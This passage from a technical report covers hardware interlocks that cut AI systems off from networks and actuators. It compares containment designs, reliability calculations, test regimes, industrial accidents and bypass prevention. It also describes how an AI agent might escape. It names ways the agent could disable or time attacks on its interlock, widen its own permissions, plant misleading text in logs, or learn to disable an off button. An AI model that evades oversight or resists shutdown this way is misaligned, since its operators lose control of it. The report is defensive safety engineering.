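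NVIDIA says detection is up to 1,000 times faster than with software-only methods that put no monitoring program on the machine, but it doesn't say how long detection takes. At that maximum, detection would take 0.6 seconds if the older method took ten minutes, or almost a minute and a half if it took a day.

*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) tested a different system, AEGIS, on agents that run on supercomputers. AEGIS checks a signed report on the agent's state at regular intervals. With one check a second, it detected all four types of attack in all three trials of each, with a median detection time of about 500 milliseconds. The medians for the four types differed by less than 0.2 milliseconds, so the testers probably started every attack halfway between two checks. An attack that began just after a check would go unnoticed for about a second.

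If a quarantine takes 5 milliseconds to impose, about 6 megabytes can leave in that time over a link that carries 10 gigabits a second. If detection takes another 500 milliseconds, a further 625 megabytes can leave. A buyer should ask NVIDIA for the total time from the start of an attack to the last packet to escape, with separate figures for rules and classifiers.

### Evidence and availability

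All of Sentry's performance figures come from NVIDIA. Infosecurity Magazine attributes the quarantine time to the company and cites no independent test. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA*, a German trade press article, calls it an open question whether Sentry can reliably detect all unwanted behavior. Detection depends partly on how well each owner writes the rules.

Putting the checks on a network processor has better support. *SADRA* (2026), a paper on access control in data centres, explains that such a processor can check every remote request while keeping its rules out of reach of the host computer's software. It names BlueField as a system that places security functions there. NVIDIA claims that attackers can't tamper with or bypass the rules that BlueField enforces, which is too strong because attackers could compromise the card's own software or its administrators' accounts.

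Hardwareluxx also points out that NVIDIA supplies both the hardware that runs the agents and the hardware that monitors them. A flaw in shared software or security keys could disable both the agent's sandbox and the monitor. An owner could reduce this risk by adding a simple relay from another manufacturer.

According to WWT, a company that installs such systems, traffic on InfiniBand, a fast internal network for training models, goes through different network cards and not through BlueField-4. DOCA Argus can still collect some information about this traffic from the computer's memory. But blocking traffic at BlueField-4 would leave the InfiniBand connection open, so an agent might reach another machine and leave through that one.

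In October, NVIDIA described the whole design, now called the OpenShell Reference Architecture, as available. In the same press release, NVIDIA warns that many of the products and features in the release "remain in various stages". Anyone can download OpenShell, but Sentry needs supported hardware, according to Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon*. The article quotes the chief executive of Scale AI, an AI data company, as saying that the company already uses the reference design. The banks BBVA and Santander are still exploring it.

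### Comparing the two

| | Guillotine | Sentry |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The detector's alarm, a failed internal check, a lost heartbeat or three votes | A broken rule, unapproved software or a classifier's judgement |
| Cut | The supervisor closes ports, and from level 4 switches disconnect the cables | BlueField-4 blocks the agent's traffic |
| Remaining powers | Limited inputs and outputs at level 2, and none from level 3 | None for the quarantined agent, though the model can keep running |
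| Reset | Five of seven administrators | No procedure in NVIDIA's October press release |
| Trusted parts | Custom chips, the supervisor's software, the detector, the switches and at least three honest administrators | BlueField-4 and its software, the owner's rules and the people who manage them |
| Evidence | A workshop paper | A product with the vendor's own performance figures |

Guillotine has the better reset because its rules prevent the software from releasing the model and require broad agreement among people to release it. For Sentry, the owner should find out who can release a quarantined agent and whether the agent could obtain that person's credentials. NVIDIA says a product from the software company ServiceNow can revoke an agent's access across software and hardware within seconds. If restoring access is just as easy, one stolen administrator account could be enough to reconnect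 the agent.

Sentry is the more practical choice for Example B because an owner can use it without waiting for new kinds of chip. It isn't strictly a hardware interlock, since software on the card reads the messages and applies the rules. However, it could be one of the triggers for a hardware interlock if it sent the heartbeat that keeps a relay in the outside cable closed, and stopped sending it when it quarantined an agent or crashed.

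The waterworks in Example A needs much less. Two relays and a short list of permitted addresses would do most of what either design does.

### Later designs and prototypes

Newer designs try to get some of Guillotine's separation from existing types of hardware. *Airlock* (2026) proposes putting the agent and its supervisor in two separate "confidential" virtual machines, with the supervisor handling all of the agent's outside communication. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs on a real one. If it is confidential, the processor protects its memory even from the operating system underneath. Arm, AMD and Intel all have processor features for such machines, so Airlock doesn't need Guillotine's special cores. But the protection depends on how well those features work, and two virtual machines on one processor may share internal circuits, which Guillotine uses separate cores to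 avoid.

AEGIS has four levels of response, which makes it the closest of these to Guillotine's scale. It slows the agent by limiting its processor time and memory for a minor violation, blocks it from shared storage for a moderate one, pauses it for a severe one, and ends its job and revokes its credentials for a critical one. Like advisory-only mode, blocking shared storage removes a power while leaving the agent running, but the agent keeps its other tools.

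*Governable AI* (2025) describes a prototype of the other half of the interlock, which removes the AI system's power to act. The designers set up a Linux computer so that only a rule-enforcing module could open the channel to the actuators, the devices that carry out physical actions. A program simulating a malicious AI system then tried to open the channel. The kernel blocked and logged the attempt, and the designers say it would block even a program with full administrator rights. At the waterworks, this would stop the AI system from sending a chlorine setting directly to the dosing equipment. The command cable would still need its relay, however, because the kernel is software.

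## How reliable the interlock must be and how it is tested

No interlock works every time, so its owner has to decide how often it may fail. The standards IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 express that limit as a probability of failure on demand (PFD), which engineers can design for. The PFD is the average chance that the interlock doesn't work when it is needed.

### From a hazard to a number

Engineers estimate how often the danger will arise and decide how often people can tolerate the harm. Suppose the waterworks in Example A expects 0.5 demands a year, or one every two years, and can tolerate 0.001 harmful events a year, or one in a thousand years. The largest acceptable PFD is

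0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002

so the interlock may fail on at most 1 demand in 500. The standards sort such figures into four bands, called safety integrity levels (SILs).

| SIL | PFD, for rare demands | Dangerous failures per million hours, for frequent demands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 to 10 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.1 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 0.001 to 0.01 |

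A PFD of 0.002 is in the SIL 2 band, but requiring only "SIL 2" would be too loose. An interlock with a PFD of 0.009 is also in that band, and it would allow 0.0045 harmful events a year, more than four times the limit.

The last column applies when an interlock faces more than one demand a year, which is HSE's threshold. The agent cluster in Example B could easily exceed it. If the agents created a demand every week, one would occur within days of a hidden fault developing in the interlock, so harmful events would be about as frequent as dangerous failures. Keeping harmful events to 0.001 a year would require a rate of at most 0.11 dangerous failures per million hours.

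The demand rate is the least certain number in this calculation. Chemical plants have decades of records, but AI systems have changed so fast that last year's record may be a poor guide to next year's demand rate. If the waterworks has underestimated its demand rate by a factor of ten, the interlock needs to be ten times as reliable, which is one SIL higher. The owner should start with a pessimistic estimate and correct it by counting real demands.

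The PFD also covers the whole chain, including the trigger. The classifier in Claude Code missed 17% of dangerous actions in Anthropic's test. An interlock that relied on it alone would have a PFD of at least 0.17, which is too high even for SIL 1. At 0.5 demands a year, it would allow 0.085 harmful events a year, which is 85 times the limit. Better relays wouldn't help, because the classifier would still miss the same actions. SIL 2 is realistic only for dangers that a simple trigger can detect.

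### The written specification

IEC 61511 requires a written specification before anyone builds the interlock. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) examines 34 incidents involving control systems. Inadequate specification was the main cause of 44% of them, and changes after commissioning caused another 20%, according to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*. The sample is small and the analysis dates from 1995, but HSE said in 2003 that the lessons still applied.

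For the two examples, a specification might contain the following entries. The figures are illustrative.

| Entry | Example A: waterworks | Example B: agent cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Danger sign and set point | Any traffic to an address outside the vendor's list | More than 500 gigabytes out in a day, an open enclosure or three missed heartbeats |
| Safe state | No vendor link, no path for AI commands, conventional controllers on approved settings | No outside links, no working access keys, no running tools |
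| Time limit | 1 second | 0.2 seconds, in which a 10-gigabit link can carry 250 megabytes |
| Reliability | PFD of 0.002 or less | 0.11 dangerous failures per million hours or fewer |
| Spurious trips | One in five years at most | Two a year at most |
| Response to lost power or a broken wire | Trip | Trip |
| Reset | A key at the relay box, after staff have found the cause | The same, with a second person's approval |
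| Proof test | Interval, method and pass mark | Interval, method and pass mark |

The specification must also list every link the interlock has to cut, who may take the interlock out of service and for how long, and which dangers it isn't designed to stop. An instruction such as "disconnect the AI system in an emergency" gives testers no criterion for passing or failing, and a builder could follow it and still overlook the management network. Whenever the owner gives the AI system a new tool or connection, someone must check it against the specification.

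### How often one channel fails

A relay that has stuck shut looks the same as a working one until it fails to open on command. Lecture notes from NTNU, the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, distinguish two kinds of test that can find such failures before the interlock is needed. A diagnostic test is automatic and partial, like the self-checks built into much equipment. A proof test is a periodic test of whether the interlock can perform its function.

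Let L be the rate of dangerous failures that only a proof test can find, and T the time between proof tests. The chance of such a failure between two tests is about LT. It can happen at any point in the interval, so on average it stays hidden for half of it. For one channel, this gives

PFD = LT ÷ 2

which matches the definition that Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, give of average PFD as the mean fraction of a test interval for which the function is down.

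Suppose L is 2 failures in a million hours. With a yearly test, T is 8,760 hours and the PFD is 0.0088, more than four times the waterworks' limit. With a monthly test, the PFD is 0.00073. The longest test interval that meets the limit is 2,000 hours, or about 83 days.

### Two or three channels

Engineers can also add channels. In an either-of-two arrangement, two relays sit in series in a cable and either can cut the link, so the interlock fails only if both relays have failed. The chance of this at time t after the last test is about (Lt)², which averages (LT)² ÷ 3 over the interval. In a two-of-three arrangement, any two failures defeat the interlock. Three channels contain three possible pairs, so the PFD is three times as high, or (LT)².

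These formulas assume that the channels fail independently. A common-cause failure, such as a bad batch of relays, disables them together. If b is the fraction of failures with a common cause, the PFDs become

either of two: ((1 − b)LT)² ÷ 3 + bLT ÷ 2

two of three: ((1 − b)LT)² + bLT ÷ 2

*Simplified formulae for complex architectures* (Groot, 2025) gives similar formulas in terms of the PFD of a single channel. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (61508 Association, 2024) gives the standard's fuller versions, which add repair times and the failures that diagnostic tests find. These additions matter if the AI system keeps running while staff repair a channel.

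With a yearly test and a common-cause fraction b of 10%, the either-of-two PFD is about 0.00096. Common-cause failures account for 0.00088 of this and independent failures for 0.00008. Making the two channels less alike would therefore help much more than using better relays of the same type. If b fell to 2%, the PFD would fall to 0.00027.

The voting arrangement also affects spurious trips. The next table assumes that a fault makes each channel trip falsely once in five years, that staff repair it within a day, and that 10% of these faults also have a common cause.

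| Arrangement | PFD with a yearly test | Spurious trips a year |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.0088 | 0.2 |
| Both of two must trip | 0.017 | 0.02 |
| Either of two | 0.00096 | 0.38 |
| Two of three | 0.0011 | 0.02 |

Requiring both of two channels to trip almost eliminates spurious trips but nearly doubles the probability of failure on demand (PFD) compared with a single channel. Letting either channel trip the interlock on its own has the reverse effect. Requiring two of three channels is almost as good as the better of these arrangements on each measure, but it needs a third channel. The table covers only equipment faults, and false alarms from a classifier would add many more spurious trips.

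The waterworks allows at most one spurious trip in five years, which rules out a design in which either of two channels can trip the interlock. A design that trips only when two of three channels agree meets both limits. A single channel tested monthly also meets them, and it needs less equipment but more staff time.

The waterworks interlock has to open both the vendor link and the command cable. If each has its own two-of-three arrangement, the chance that at least one stays connected is about 0.0022, just over the limit, so the owner would have to test slightly more often than once a year.

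### Salem's two breakers

The Salem nuclear plant had two trip breakers in series, so either one could have dropped the control rods, but the breakers failed twice in February 1983.

NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, an analysis of the two events, explains how the first failure, on 22 February, went unnoticed. The reactor was starting up, at 20% power, when the water level in its steam generators fell rapidly. The automatic signal went out, but neither breaker opened. About three seconds later, an operator tripped the reactor by hand because of the falling level. Investigators looked into the reasons for the manual trip but missed the failure of the automatic one. On 25 February, at 12% power, the breakers failed again, and 25 seconds passed before the manual trip. A review of the records after this second failure revealed the first. NRC put the chance of core damage at about 1 in 430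 for each event.

The manual trip worked because it also sent current to a separate "shunt" coil in each breaker. The automatic signal only cut power to the undervoltage coil, whose latch was sticking.

NRC's *Salem Restart Status Report* (1983) found that both latches had worn surfaces, dirt and a lack of lubrication, and had received no preventive maintenance since installation. Earlier failures had involved one breaker at a time. At Salem's second reactor, one breaker failed a test in August 1982 and one failed during a real trip in January 1983. *Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01* also mentions earlier failures of one breaker in a pair. When either of two breakers is enough to shut down the reactor, a single failure does no harm, so it is easy to treat it as a repair job instead of a sign that the other breaker may fail too.

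*Proposed Scram Breaker Test Frequencies at Salem Unit 1* (Houston, 1983) shows how much the calculated test interval depends on common cause. Houston, an NRC manager, calculated how often the plant should test the breakers to reach a PFD of 0.00003. He first treated the pair as one system that had failed once in 250 reactor-years, and the one-channel formula gave an interval of 6 days. He then treated the breakers as independent, with 21 individual failures in 220 reactor-years, and the either-of-two formula gave 35 days. Using Westinghouse's own failure data gave 2.5 years, about 150 times the shortest interval. Houston warned that both models might be "grossly oversimplified".

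More frequent tests might not have caught the fault. The plant already tested each undervoltage coil every two months, but the NRC judged those tests ineffective at detecting this kind of failure. After the January failure, staff cleaned and lubricated the first reactor's breakers. Both worked on 20 February but failed two days later. The formulas assume that a failed part stays failed until a test finds it, but a sticky latch can fail intermittently.

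Measurements can reveal this kind of decline before a pass-or-fail test does. According to the NRC, Westinghouse expected its breakers to need no more than 31 ounces of force to trip, and one at Salem needed 38. The NRC also wanted monthly timing tests so that staff could compare each result with earlier ones. The owner of a network relay can likewise record how long the relay takes to open and compare the times.

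NRC mainly changed the equipment by making the automatic signal operate the shunt coil as well, and required plants to test the two coils independently. The coils work in opposite ways, so a fault that disables one is less likely to disable the other. According to NRC meeting notes, W. Kerr objected, pointing out that poor maintenance and poor management had caused the Salem failure. He asked how a different shutdown system, which NRC's task force had also proposed, would address that problem. In papers on the rule, NRC staff argued that common-cause failure justified a second method of interrupting the power.

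Kerr had a point, because a plant that neglects one device may neglect two. But different mechanisms rarely wear out at the same rate. At Salem, for example, the shunt coils worked both times in the same badly maintained breakers. The problem was also wider than one plant's management. NRC's *Failures of the Undervoltage Trip Function of Reactor Trip System Breakers* (1983) describes breaker failures reported the following month at two reactors at San Onofre, California.

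### Proof tests, partial tests and drills

A partial test exercises some of the interlock without interrupting service. A cluster with two internet connections could open the relay in one while traffic uses the other. Because a partial test misses some failures, the PFD depends on the share it finds, C:

PFD = C × LT₁ ÷ 2 + (1 − C) × LT₂ ÷ 2

Here T₁ is the time between partial tests and T₂ the time between full ones. For the single channel described above, with monthly partial tests and yearly full ones, the PFD is 0.0031 if the partial test finds 70% of hidden failures and 0.0015 if it finds 90%. Only the second figure is within the waterworks' limit.

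The full test may also miss some failures, which 61508 Association's *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023) calls "residual" failures. Suppose a monthly test finds 90% of hidden failures, and the rest stay hidden until the equipment is replaced after ten years. The PFD is then 0.0094, which is worse than with a perfect test once a year.

The same document covers staggered testing. If staff test both channels of a pair on the same day each year, a common-cause failure can stay hidden for up to a year. If they test one in January and the other in July, the maximum is six months, provided that whoever finds a failed channel checks the other immediately. In the example, this halves the PFD to about 0.0005 without any extra tests.

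Testing too often can do harm. Salem's owner proposed weekly tests of the shunt coil, but Houston thought this might be counterproductive. During a test, a single train of logic controlled both breakers still protecting the reactor, and staff might not restore the system properly afterwards. Operation also wears the parts, and NRC considered wear from frequent use the most probable cause of Salem's failures.

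If a monthly test takes a single-channel interlock out of service for an hour, the AI system runs unprotected for 1 hour in every 730. That adds 0.0014 to the PFD, raising it from 0.00073 to 0.0021, just over the limit, so the waterworks should switch the AI system off or disconnect it by hand during the test.

A full disconnection drill trips everything at once, and staff then run the site in its safe state. It can expose problems that no test of a single relay would find. For example, a forgotten modem might keep the site online even though every relay opened, or a conventional controller might need a licence check over the link that the interlock has just cut. The drill also gives operators practice at taking over, which the pilots of flight 447 lacked.

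### What a test must show

At the waterworks, a full test could follow these steps:

1. Use the AI system's account to raise the chlorine dose from 1.5 to 1.6 milligrams per litre, and confirm that the dosing equipment obeys. Then restore the original dose.
2. Send a harmless message to an unlisted address and measure the time until the vendor link goes dead.
3. Try to reach the AI system from outside through the vendor link, the maintenance connections and any modem.
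4. Repeat the dose command by the usual route, then send it directly to the dosing controller's network address. The controller's own log should show that neither command arrived.
5. Confirm that the conventional controllers have loaded the approved settings, and that the advice screen stays blank until an operator turns it on.
6. Stop the forbidden traffic, restart the logic solver and check that the links stay dead.
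7. Reset the interlock, repeat step 1, and have a second person check the position of every switch and relay.

Step 4 tests whether advisory-only mode blocks writes. Its result means little without step 1, because a faulty test command would fail whether or not the relay had opened. A test program, rather than the model, should send the commands using the AI system's permissions, because a model asked to break its own limits may refuse, and the refusal would look like a successful block.

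Staff should also test the fail-safe features separately by unplugging the power, disconnecting a sensor wire and stopping the heartbeat.

In Example B, a test program takes the place of an agent. It starts a large download before the trip, because some equipment lets existing connections continue. After the trip, the program tries to load a web page, look up an internet address, reach the management network, write to shared disks, run code and start another agent. A computer outside the cluster counts the bytes that arrive after the set point, and tries a set of test keys at every outside service, immediately and again an hour later. If the owner plans to use the model at the terminal, staff also need to check that it still answers there.

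A full drill would make the cluster's customers lose some work, so the owner could run partial tests every month and a full drill during scheduled maintenance. Every real or spurious trip also serves as a test, but only if someone checks afterwards that each channel worked, which nobody did at Salem after the trip on 22 February.

### Buncefield's test lever

Routine tests at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, could leave a safety switch unable to work, according to *Buncefield*, a 2011 report by the COMAH Competent Authority, which regulates Britain's major-hazard sites. On the night of 10 December 2005, Tank 912 was filling with petrol. A gauge showed the level in the control room and would sound alarms as the tank filled. A separate high-level switch, set above the alarm levels, would close the pipeline valves automatically.

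At 3:05 a.m. the gauge stuck. The tank kept filling, but the reading never reached the alarm levels, and the high-level switch didn't trip. Petrol began to overflow at 5:37 a.m. and formed a vapour cloud about 360 metres across. Someone pressed the fire alarm at 6:01 a.m., which started a water pump, and a spark from the pump probably set off the explosion. Over 40 people were injured, and the fire lasted five days.

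The switch had a test lever. Raising it simulated a full tank, and the horizontal position was for normal operation. Lowering it was useful only in tanks where the switch had to detect a low level, and on Tank 912 doing so disabled the switch. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal, but the maintenance contractor thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering and didn't fit it. After a test, the lever could be left in the lower position or fall into it.

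So the switch could pass its test and stop working minutes later. IChemE, Britain's Institution of Chemical Engineers, notes that maintenance tests showed the switch working while operating staff said it was not. The tank's original switch could not be checked, according to the JRC, the European Commission's research centre. The new one was easier to test, but its test lever gave it a new way to fail. The manufacturer later added a pin that stops the lever from going below horizontal.

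A low failure rate for the switch would have made no difference with the lever down. The demand rate was also higher than anyone realised. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, a rate of about 50 a year, and each occasion could have led to a demand on the switch. Staff hadn't recorded these faults in the defect log, so the operations manager didn't know how often they occurred. The supervisors' screen also displayed a red emergency stop button that nobody had connected to the valves.

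An AI interlock will probably need a test mode too, so that technicians can test the logic without cutting the link each time. The test switch should either return to normal by itself or keep the link disconnected until it is back in its normal position. Every test should end with a check that the interlock is back in service.

### How many tests prove a PFD

Suppose the interlock has worked in all of n independent trials. If its true PFD is p, the chance of this is (1 − p) to the power n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n, so 3 ÷ n is the approximate 95% upper bound on the PFD. Showing that the PFD is at most 0.001 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing that it meets the waterworks' 0.002 takes about 1,500. At one test a month, 1,500 trials take 125 years, but an owner of 100 identical interlocks could finish in 15 months by testing each one monthly. If one trial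 failed, the number needed would rise from 1,500 to about 2,400.

Salem's new trip coils had to work 25 times at the factory and 10 times after installation. Passing all 35 trials puts an upper bound of about 9% on a coil's chance of failing each time it is used. The plant's owner also agreed to run a breaker through 2,000 cycles on a test bench, 1,000 with each coil. If there were no failures, the upper bound for each coil would be 0.3%.

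Even that figure would be optimistic, because the trials don't resemble real demands. A relay that opens 1,000 times in a day is warm and its contacts are moving, while the relay in a network cable may sit still for a year before its first demand, when its contacts may be stuck or its lubricant dried out. The repeated trips also use up part of the tested relay's life.

Failures in testing need strict treatment. One version of Salem's programme required more trips after a failure, up to 50. NRC rejected this and said that a coil that failed once should not go into the reactor. If a device can be retested until it passes, the final run of successes is weak evidence of its PFD.

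Tests of a whole interlock can therefore show that it works, but rarely that its PFD is low enough. To show that, engineers put failure rates recorded for large numbers of similar parts into the formulas above. AI classifiers have no comparable record of failures, though their owners can run thousands of trials cheaply.

### Failures that aren't random

The formulas describe parts that fail at random, like a relay that wears out, but many important failures aren't random. The incidents in HSE's study came mostly from bad specifications, bad designs and later changes. If the specification omits the management network, the interlock will never disconnect it, however good the relays are. If there is a 1% chance that a design fault makes the interlock useless, the overall PFD is about 0.011, even if the formulas give 0.00096. Nobody knows whether 1% is the right figure, and the Therac-25's safety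 analysis shows how easily a made-up probability can look precise.

Multiplying the demand rate by the PFD is valid only if demands and failures are unrelated. In a chemical plant, high pressure usually doesn't cause the pressure switch to fail, but an intruder, or an AI agent looking for a way out, may disable the interlock before doing something that should trip it. If this happened in one demand out of ten, the PFD would be at least 0.1. An attacker could also wait for a test that takes the interlock out of service, so a PFD averaged over the year doesn't apply to an attack timed this way.

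Safety engineers can reasonably reply that a safety integrity level (SIL) covers more than the probability of failure on demand (PFD). IEC 61508 also sets requirements for preventing design faults, which become stricter with each level, so a relay with a very low failure rate doesn't qualify on that figure alone. Engineers can also use diversity, fault injection and separate security requirements.

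Diversity means using channels that work differently. In Example B, a program on the network card could count outgoing data while a fixed circuit measured the activity on the cable, so a software bug would disable only one channel. The relays could come from two manufacturers, and one could open on loss of power while the other opened when a battery-backed circuit energised it, like Salem's two coils. But if both channels are built from the same specification, both will lack anything it leaves out.

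Fault injection means deliberately breaking the interlock to see what happens. A technician can put a wire across a relay's contacts to imitate a weld, freeze the classifier while its heartbeat program keeps running, or load an old set of firewall rules. Each fault should trip the interlock or raise an alarm. Moving Buncefield's lever through all its positions would have revealed the dangerous one in minutes. The method finds only the faults someone thinks to try, so people other than the designers should choose some of them.

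Security needs its own requirements, and the 2016 edition of IEC 61511 calls for a security risk assessment of the safety system. For an AI interlock, one requirement might be that no account accessible to the AI system can change a set point, block a trip or reset the latch. Testers with the AI system's permissions and full knowledge of the design could then spend several weeks trying to defeat the interlock. If they fail, that is useful evidence, but it doesn't establish a probability of failure on demand (PFD), because the next attacker may be more skilled or try something new.

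The reply justifies using the formulas for tasks such as comparing voting arrangements and choosing test intervals. But a calculated PFD is a best case, and the true figure is worse by an amount that nobody can calculate. The gap is probably smaller at the waterworks, where many demands would come from sensor faults and ordinary errors. It could be very large in the agent cluster, where the source of the demand may also be looking for weaknesses in the interlock.

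## How interlocks are bypassed and how to prevent it

A bypass is any deliberate disabling of an interlock, authorised or not. Staff, an outside attacker or the AI system itself can bypass an interlock. Staff probably do it most often, because they have the keys and tools and a trip interrupts their work.

### Why staff bypass interlocks

The best evidence comes from German factories. Between 2003 and 2005, researchers for Germany's industrial accident insurers studied the guards on metalworking machines, such as doors that stop a lathe when someone opens them. *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) describes two surveys. In the general survey, 940 people, about two-thirds of them inspectors or safety specialists, estimated how common tampering was. In the detailed survey, inspectors recorded 202 actual cases, with the help of the machine's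 operator where possible.

In *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006), the 940 respondents estimated on average that workers had bypassed 37% of guards, 14% permanently and 23% temporarily. These figures are opinions rather than counts, and the companies' own safety specialists gave a lower estimate, just under a third.

Workers bypassed guards mainly to save time. Of the answers to an open question about motives, 22% mentioned faster work, 14% pressure to meet deadlines or targets, and 7% higher output. In the 202 cases, tampering took 12 minutes on average, and about three-quarters of cases needed no special tool or key. When workers had bypassed a guard for one job, such as setting up the machine, they left it bypassed during automatic running in 69% of cases.

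On a scale from 1 to 6, operators rated the hazard from the bypass at 2.5 on average, while inspectors rated it at 4.2. Apfeld and colleagues explain that people who bypass a guard many times without an accident come to think it is harmless. The same could easily happen with an AI interlock. If the waterworks in Example A has a demand every two years on average, a bypass left in place for a year has a 61% chance of having no consequences.

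In 30% to 40% of the cases that involved setting up or automatic running, the machine also offered no safe way to do the job with the guard working. In 19 cases, the manufacturer's service staff had shown people how to bypass the guard. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) also cites the lack of safe solutions for setting up and troubleshooting as a cause. *Why CNC machine operatives defeat guard interlocks*, an article on British research, identifies poor machine design as a major factor.

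*Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, published by DGUV, the accident insurers' umbrella body, reports a newer survey. The 839 people surveyed between 2020 and 2022 estimated that 27% of machines had bypassed guards. This survey covered more industries and asked about machines instead of guards, so the fall from 37% may not be real. For wood and metal companies alone, the figure was 40%. Where managers tolerated bypasses, the estimate was 33% of machines, compared with 23% elsewhere. Tolerance is a plausible cause of the difference, but the survey can't show that it was the cause.

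In Example B, the agent cluster, an engineer could bypass a relay in less than a minute by running a spare network cable around it. An engineer whose customers are waiting has the same motive to do this as the lathe operators.

### Making bypasses rarer and safer

The most direct way to prevent a bypass is to remove the reason for it. If the cluster has more spurious trips than the two a year its specification allows, the owner should fix the trigger instead of expecting staff to tolerate them. Staff also need a safe way to do essential work while the links are down. For example, an inward data diode could bring in software updates, so that nobody has to reconnect the internet to install them.

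Some bypasses are unavoidable, such as when a technician has to replace a sensor. But every hour of bypass raises the interlock's average probability of failure on demand (PFD). The waterworks' PFD limit is 0.002. A single channel tested monthly has a PFD of 0.00073, which leaves room for about 11 hours of bypass a year. A bypass that someone forgot over a three-day weekend would add 0.0082, about four times the limit.

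An authorised bypass should therefore end automatically. A technician could turn a key that starts the bypass and a four-hour timer. A lamp at the relay box and an alarm in the control room would stay on until the bypass ends. When the time runs out, the interlock goes back into service and trips if the sensor is still missing. Someone other than the technician should approve the bypass and receive the alarm, because the person who wants to finish the job is poorly placed to judge the risk.

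The bypass should also cover as little as possible. With three channels, staff can take one out of service and set the logic to trip if either of the other two detects danger. If the work disables the whole interlock, they should first stop the AI system from acting.

Trapped-key locks can enforce that order. One lock holds the key until the equipment is safe, and a second lock works only with that key. In the cluster, an engineer would have to switch off the machines that run the agents' tools to release the key. The engineer would then use the key to operate the bypass switch, where it would stay trapped until the bypass ended. Nobody could restart the tools during the bypass, because restarting them would require the same key.

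A duplicate key defeats this arrangement. Apfeld and colleagues cite a draft amendment to the European standard on interlocking devices, which lists spare keys, screwdrivers and pliers among the readily available objects people might use to bypass an interlock. A network cable is just as easy to find in a data centre. The relay and both ends of its cable should therefore be in a locked cabinet, and staff should check during tests that no traffic gets around the open relay. Staff also need to know what each lock is for. At Buncefield, the contractor left off a padlock that would have kept the high-level switch working.

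Managers have to support these measures. In DGUV's survey, 67% of respondents named a clear commitment by management among the most effective ways to prevent bypasses, and 49% wanted tougher action when bypasses occur. But punishment alone could teach staff to hide bypasses. When an engineer reports that an interlock is hard to work with, managers learn why staff might bypass it.

### The Triton attack

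In August 2017, attackers used the Triton malware against the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, which could shut the plant down when conditions became dangerous. The attackers had been in the company's office network for at least a year before they reached the safety system, according to *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (Jeffries, Saravia and colleagues, 2022). The malware tried to reprogram the controllers, which could have let a dangerous condition continue without a shutdown. One of the controllers' internal checks failed, and they shut the plant down safely. The US government later attributed the attack to a Russian research institute.

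The controllers had a physical defence against reprogramming, a key switch on the front that couldn't be turned over a network. Cisco's *How does Triton attack Triconex industrial safety systems* explains that they accepted new programs only when the switch was in program mode. But Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* reports a finding by the security company Dragos that the switch was in program mode during the attack. Someone had left it that way, so the attackers didn't need to turn it. The safety system was also connected to the plant's operations network, contrary to best practice.

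The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advised plants to display an alarm whenever the key switch is in program mode, and to remove and secure the key. Designers of an AI interlock could go further by wiring the switch into the relay's power supply, so that the relay cuts the outside links whenever the switch is in program mode. But every change to the logic solver's program would then interrupt service. A logic solver made of fixed relay circuits would avoid this because it has no program to change, and Jeffries and colleagues note that relay-based logic carries a lower risk of cyberattack.

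The people who supported the plant's safety system didn't at first recognise its failures as a security problem, and the company called in specialists only after repeated failures. Staff who blame an unexplained trip on a faulty part and restart the system may give an attacker another chance.

### Keeping the AI system away from its interlock

An AI system may have legitimate access to much of the site's equipment, and it can cause a bypass without malice. In Hossain and Mahmud's study, an agent widened its own file permissions just to save a file.

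The main defence is to give the AI system no input path to the logic solver. The logic solver should have no connection to the AI system's network and no remote-management port, and it should send its logs out through a data diode. The AI system will still affect what the sensors measure, because a byte counter has to count its traffic. The AI system could cause a trip, or avoid one by staying below the limit, but it couldn't change the limit. A software counter might have a bug that a specially written message could exploit, so a fixed circuit is safer.

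The AI system must also be unable to reset the latch. If the current to the relay's coil passes through a key switch at the box, no message can close the relay after a trip. The reset should require several people, as in Guillotine, and they should be on site, because remote approval relies on passwords, telephone calls or video, which an AI system might steal or imitate.

Finally, staff shouldn't use AI to maintain the interlock or assess why it tripped. If the AI system writes the logic solver's program or summarises the logs after a trip, it regains the influence that physical separation was meant to prevent. Using another company's model would still carry a risk, because text that the AI system left in the logs could mislead it. This rule will be inconvenient for engineers who use AI for most of their programming, which is another reason to keep the interlock simple enough for people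 to maintain by hand.

### Safe interruptibility

Researchers have also tried to remove the AI system's reason to interfere. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In its example, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. But it rains half the time, and then a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. The outdoor job therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors. Because being shut down reduces its reward, an agent could also learn to disable its off button.

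Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite many interruptions, it learns to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. Whether this happens depends on how the agent updates its estimate of an action's value. With a reward r and a discount g on later rewards, two standard methods move the estimate towards different targets:

Q-learning: r + g × (value of the best next action)

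Sarsa: r + g × (value of the next action actually taken)

If an interruption forces the robot back indoors, Sarsa lowers the value of going out, but Q-learning doesn't, because it assumes the robot will take the best action next. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa isn't, though a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. They prove a weaker version of the property for an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic, computable environment.

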